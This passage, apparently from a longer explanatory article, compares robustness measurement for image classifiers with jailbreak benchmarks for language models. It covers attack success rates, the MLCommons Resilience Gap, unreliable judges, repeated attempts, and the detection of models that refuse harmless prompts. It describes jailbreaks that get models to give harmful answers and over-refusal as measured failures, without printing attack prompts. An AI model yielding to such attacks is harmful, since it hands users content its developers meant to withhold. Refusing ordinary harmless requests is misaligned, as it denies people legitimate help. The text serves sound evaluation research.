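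At 8/255, the ranking of the 20 CIFAR-10 models hardly changes under the ensemble. Apart from ties, only one pair swapped places, and their AutoAttack scores differed by 0.1 points, which is one of the 1,000 test images that both methods used.

The ranking changes more when it uses the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. A model by Gowal and colleagues ranked third at 8/255, with 66.7% accuracy against the leader's 67.9%, but first by area under the curve, scoring 87.7 against 83.8 for the next model. The choice of measure caused this change, since the stronger attacks barely altered the order at 8/255.

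The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they are unsuitable for defenses that hide or distort gradients. AutoAttack also needs supplementing for these defenses, though it does include Square Attack, which is gradient-free. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges the lack of gradient-free attacks in the ensembles and suggests adding them later.

### Why a fixed attack invites overfitting

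Suppose 20 groups each add a different module to the same network, and none of the modules makes any real difference. Each module disturbs AutoAttack a little, so the measured accuracy varies around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look almost 1.9 points better than the original network, and that group is the most likely to publish, even if nobody cheats. The same selection happens within a single project when a group uses AutoAttack to choose between several versions of a module.

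Croce and colleagues foresaw this, and they invite adaptive attacks because defenses may overadapt to AutoAttack. They plan to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation. They also suspect that some attacks became overfitted to the defenses of Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, because for years researchers tested new attacks mainly on those two groups' published models.

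Talluri lists eight assumptions that the field has never properly checked. The top-ranked one is that a fixed set of attacks represents safety. If it is false, Talluri argues, every leaderboard ranking is valid only until the next attack. RobustBench evidence is less bleak for ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose scores have barely changed under outside attacks. The assumption fails mainly for networks with an unusual added part, which are the entries that someone comparing components would most want to trust.

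The results of adaptive attacks, however, are hard to compare. A defense that three experts attacked for a month may get a lower score than a weaker defense that nobody examined. A standard attack treats every model the same way, so a new component needs both kinds of test. A good first step, which takes little work, is to compute adversarial images on the network without the component and try them on the network with it. That test alone turned the neural ODE block's 4.7-point gain into a loss.

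## Do these problems carry over to attacks on language models?

Measuring an image classifier's robustness requires a limit, ε, on how much the attacker may change each image, and a known correct label for every image. Tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have neither. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers measure how often an attacker gets a harmful answer anyway, which is called a jailbreak.

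### What replaces ε and robust accuracy

A set of harmful requests takes the place of the test images, and it is usually small, often 50 to 500 requests. A judge takes the place of the labels. The judge is a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker, and it can be a person, a program that looks for phrases of refusal, or a second language model that scores the answer. The result is the attack success rate (ASR), which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define as

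ASR = (1/n) · (number of requests for which at least one of up to K answers passes the judge),

where n is the number of requests and K is the number of answers the attacker may collect for each. One harmful answer in 100 tries counts as much as 100 in 100.

Attacks on language models have no direct equivalent of ε. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a harness for such attacks, explains that an attacker can usually type almost anything, so limiting the distance from the original wording would exclude attacks that are possible in practice. The harness instead measures effort by the number of queries, the running time and the number of arithmetic operations. It logs the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of collecting answers, because some attacks use nearly all their effort on the first and others on the second.

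### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is a consortium that runs shared benchmarks for AI. For its October 2026 release, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. The design is a controlled variation in which the attack is the component. The harness sends each of 264 requests to a model as written, and sends it again in versions that an attack has altered. The generation settings and the judge stay the same, and every prompt starts a new conversation. The score is the Resilience Gap,

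RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack,

where NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of answers that the judge finds acceptable. The requests cover eleven kinds of harm, with 24 requests each. The table shows four of them.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers without attack (%) | Unsafe answers with attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
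| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

The baseline for each kind of harm comes from only 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three answers.

The average also obscures a difference between smaller and larger models. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. A model may have recognised the attack, failed to understand the altered request, or given an answer that the judge misclassified.

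They checked the judge, an ensemble of language models, against human labels for 859 answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (a reliability of 0.88), and one person labelled each of the rest. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe.

A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every model were perfectly safe, but the benchmark measured 11.08% and 18.65%. So the error rates can't hold for the benchmark's answers as a whole. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical answers, many of which must have been plain refusals. Maple and colleagues say the unsafe rates are not precise estimates. They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, but accept that its errors may differ between models and attacks.

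The benchmark records the model identifiers, generation settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates of every run. Outsiders still can't repeat the runs, because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them. Only authorised reviewers see the details. The benchmark lost two of the ten models originally selected when the company hosting them changed its offering. Maple and colleagues discovered after the run that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models under test, to write its prompts. The gap measured for Qwen may therefore be too large.

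Version 0.5 of the same benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop to 7.57 as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

### A 1% chance, fifty times

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

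| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 50 attempts (%) | 392 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 32.4 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 98.1 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 40.1 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, one paper can correctly report a success rate of 1% and another about 39% if the papers allow different numbers of attempts.

The last column comes from a real comparison, examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, eight under each of 49 settings, while the older attack had one.

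Knowing the number of attempts, K, isn't enough to convert the success rate for one K into the rate for another. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to each of ten requests 20% of the time, and a second always gives a harmful answer to two of them and never to the other eight. Both have a success rate of 20% with one attempt, but with 50 attempts the first model's rate reaches almost 100% and the second's stays at 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind when they made a model's answers more random. The rate for one attempt stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none.

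Any attack that makes many attempts should beat plain repetition of the unaltered request. One large study sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, and reported a 31% success rate with one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 answers per request, using highly random sampling, and got 83%. The best of the large study's 17 attacks reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies didn't use identical judges to decide which answers counted as successes, so the five-point difference means little.

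Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of answers allowed per request can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, another small model from 2023, one attack scored 32% with a single answer per request and a second scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five answers, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The change also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

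### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of something, in the way that a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how a treatment would do for patients in general. They define what it estimates through a threat model with three parts:

1. The success criteria s state exactly which answers count as undesirable.
2. The goal distribution 𝒟 describes the population of harmful requests from which the test set is a sample.
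3. The conditions 𝒞 state what the attacker knows and may spend.

The rule for combining attempts into one result per request completes the definition. The quantity being estimated is then the attack success probability, α.

Two success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two values of α are worth comparing. Comparing a success rate over 392 attempts with one over a single attempt fails this test, like comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another. A larger sample or a confidence interval doesn't help, since the two rates measure different things. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that each success rate is a good estimate of its α. This condition fails when the judge departs from the criteria s, or when the requests don't represent 𝒟.

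These conditions are hard to meet. Many papers never state s, and Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't tell from a paper or its code how it had computed its success rate. They exclude from their argument teams that only want to find out whether a model can be made to misbehave, since a single example is enough to show that.

### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests and scored the answers in three ways. The table gives the results for three of the attacks, averaged over the models.

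| Attack | No refusal phrase found (%) | Trained classifier (%) | Language model with scoring rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| B | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| C | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Attack A ranks first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its answers and found that 31 only restated the request. These answers contain no refusal, so the phrase search counts them as successes.

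Some of the differences could come from how each procedure picks one answer out of several. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails (filters placed around a model), rules this out by giving identical stored answers to four judges. The attack success rates still differed widely between judges, partly because they disagreed on whether to count an answer with the structure of an attack but no harmful content. Instead of these rates, the study relies on differences measured under one judge, on the grounds that a fixed judge can't distort them.

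That holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both sides. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result with one answer per request as

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In their example, two models both have α = 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. It flags 76% of model A's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a success rate of 46%. For model B it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The models are equally safe but appear 14 points apart. Even if the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so the direction of the gap is preserved but not its size.

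*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors on 6,642 human-labeled answers from four models and five attacks. An automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other widely used judges did little better than guessing on a balanced subset. These results don't extend to all answers, because the selection left out easy cases, such as clear refusals that the first judge had passed as safe. They do apply to flagged answers, which are the ones counted in an attack's success rate.

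Attacks that collect many answers gain most from this weakness, because each extra answer is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate dropped to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. Taking a vote among several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

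### Requests, answer length and silent updates

The requests in a test set may not be harmful. The study with 17 attacks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate providers' rules, and reported success rates of up to 94% in some categories without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, would clearly not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. The way requests are chosen matters too. MLCommons kept requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and then favoured those that most models had answered safely. This leaves attacks room to increase unsafe answers, so a different selection would probably give a different gap between results with and without attacks.

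Answer length is easier to overlook. *HarmBench* (2024), an early benchmark for such attacks, found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a model generates drastically changes the success rate, and that earlier work had not standardised it. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the measured rates fell as answers grew longer. One would expect this if a model starts to comply but refuses a few sentences later, since a test that cuts the answer short misses the refusal. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) still found no common standard, and argued for judging the complete answer, as a user would see it.

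A model that runs on a company's servers can change between two tests. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested the same attack on GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of requests GPT-4 answered fell from 78.0% to 31.0%, while GPT-3.5's share fell only from 100% to 96%. Two papers that tested GPT-4 in those months could have reported results 47 percentage points apart, even with the same requests, attack and judge.

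Recording a model's name doesn't establish which version was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that one DeepSeek model name had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine model providers it examined lets an outsider confirm that the model answering today is the one tested in the provider's published safety evaluation. Such confirmation is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed model by a digital fingerprint of its contents.

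### Which lessons transfer

Most of the practical lessons from image models apply without change. Attack code still needs checking. AdversariaLLM raised the success rate of one attack by up to 28% by correcting how the program handles text. The software that runs the model also matters. With Llama 3.1 8B and no randomness in the answers, a standard program gave the same 256-token answer to a prompt processed in a batch as to the prompt processed alone only 19% of the time. The corrected program did so 71% of the time. Sampling error is larger than for image models, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points with 50 requests, compared with 0.5 with 10,000 images.

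Clean accuracy has a counterpart for language models too, which is whether a model still answers harmless prompts. A model that refuses everything resists every attack, so AdversariaLLM includes sets of 250 and 1,000 such prompts to detect models that refuse too much.

Other parts of the image framework do not carry over. For images, measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true value, since every attacked image has a known label. For language models, a judge decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. A flagged answer is not evidence of success until someone has checked the judge, and the measured success rate can be too high or too low. RobustBench also excludes models with random components, whereas language models normally choose their words at random.

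The images within 8/255 of a photograph form a definite set, so true robust accuracy is a definite number. The deepest difference for language models is that nobody can define such a set for the ways to phrase, disguise or spread out a request. There is therefore no worst case to approach, and a low attack success rate shows only that the model resisted the attacks included in the test. The MLCommons release covers known attacks that consist of a single text prompt, and leaves out longer conversations, images and models that use tools. Adaptive attacks are even more important for language models, and their results are just as hard to standardise.

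The number of attempts can partly replace ε. Nguyen and colleagues propose plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which gives a counterpart to the robustness curve. A harness can run a similar check on this curve, because the share of requests with at least one flagged answer must never fall as attempts are added. Each curve still describes only one attack, and a new attack can change the success rate at every number of attempts.
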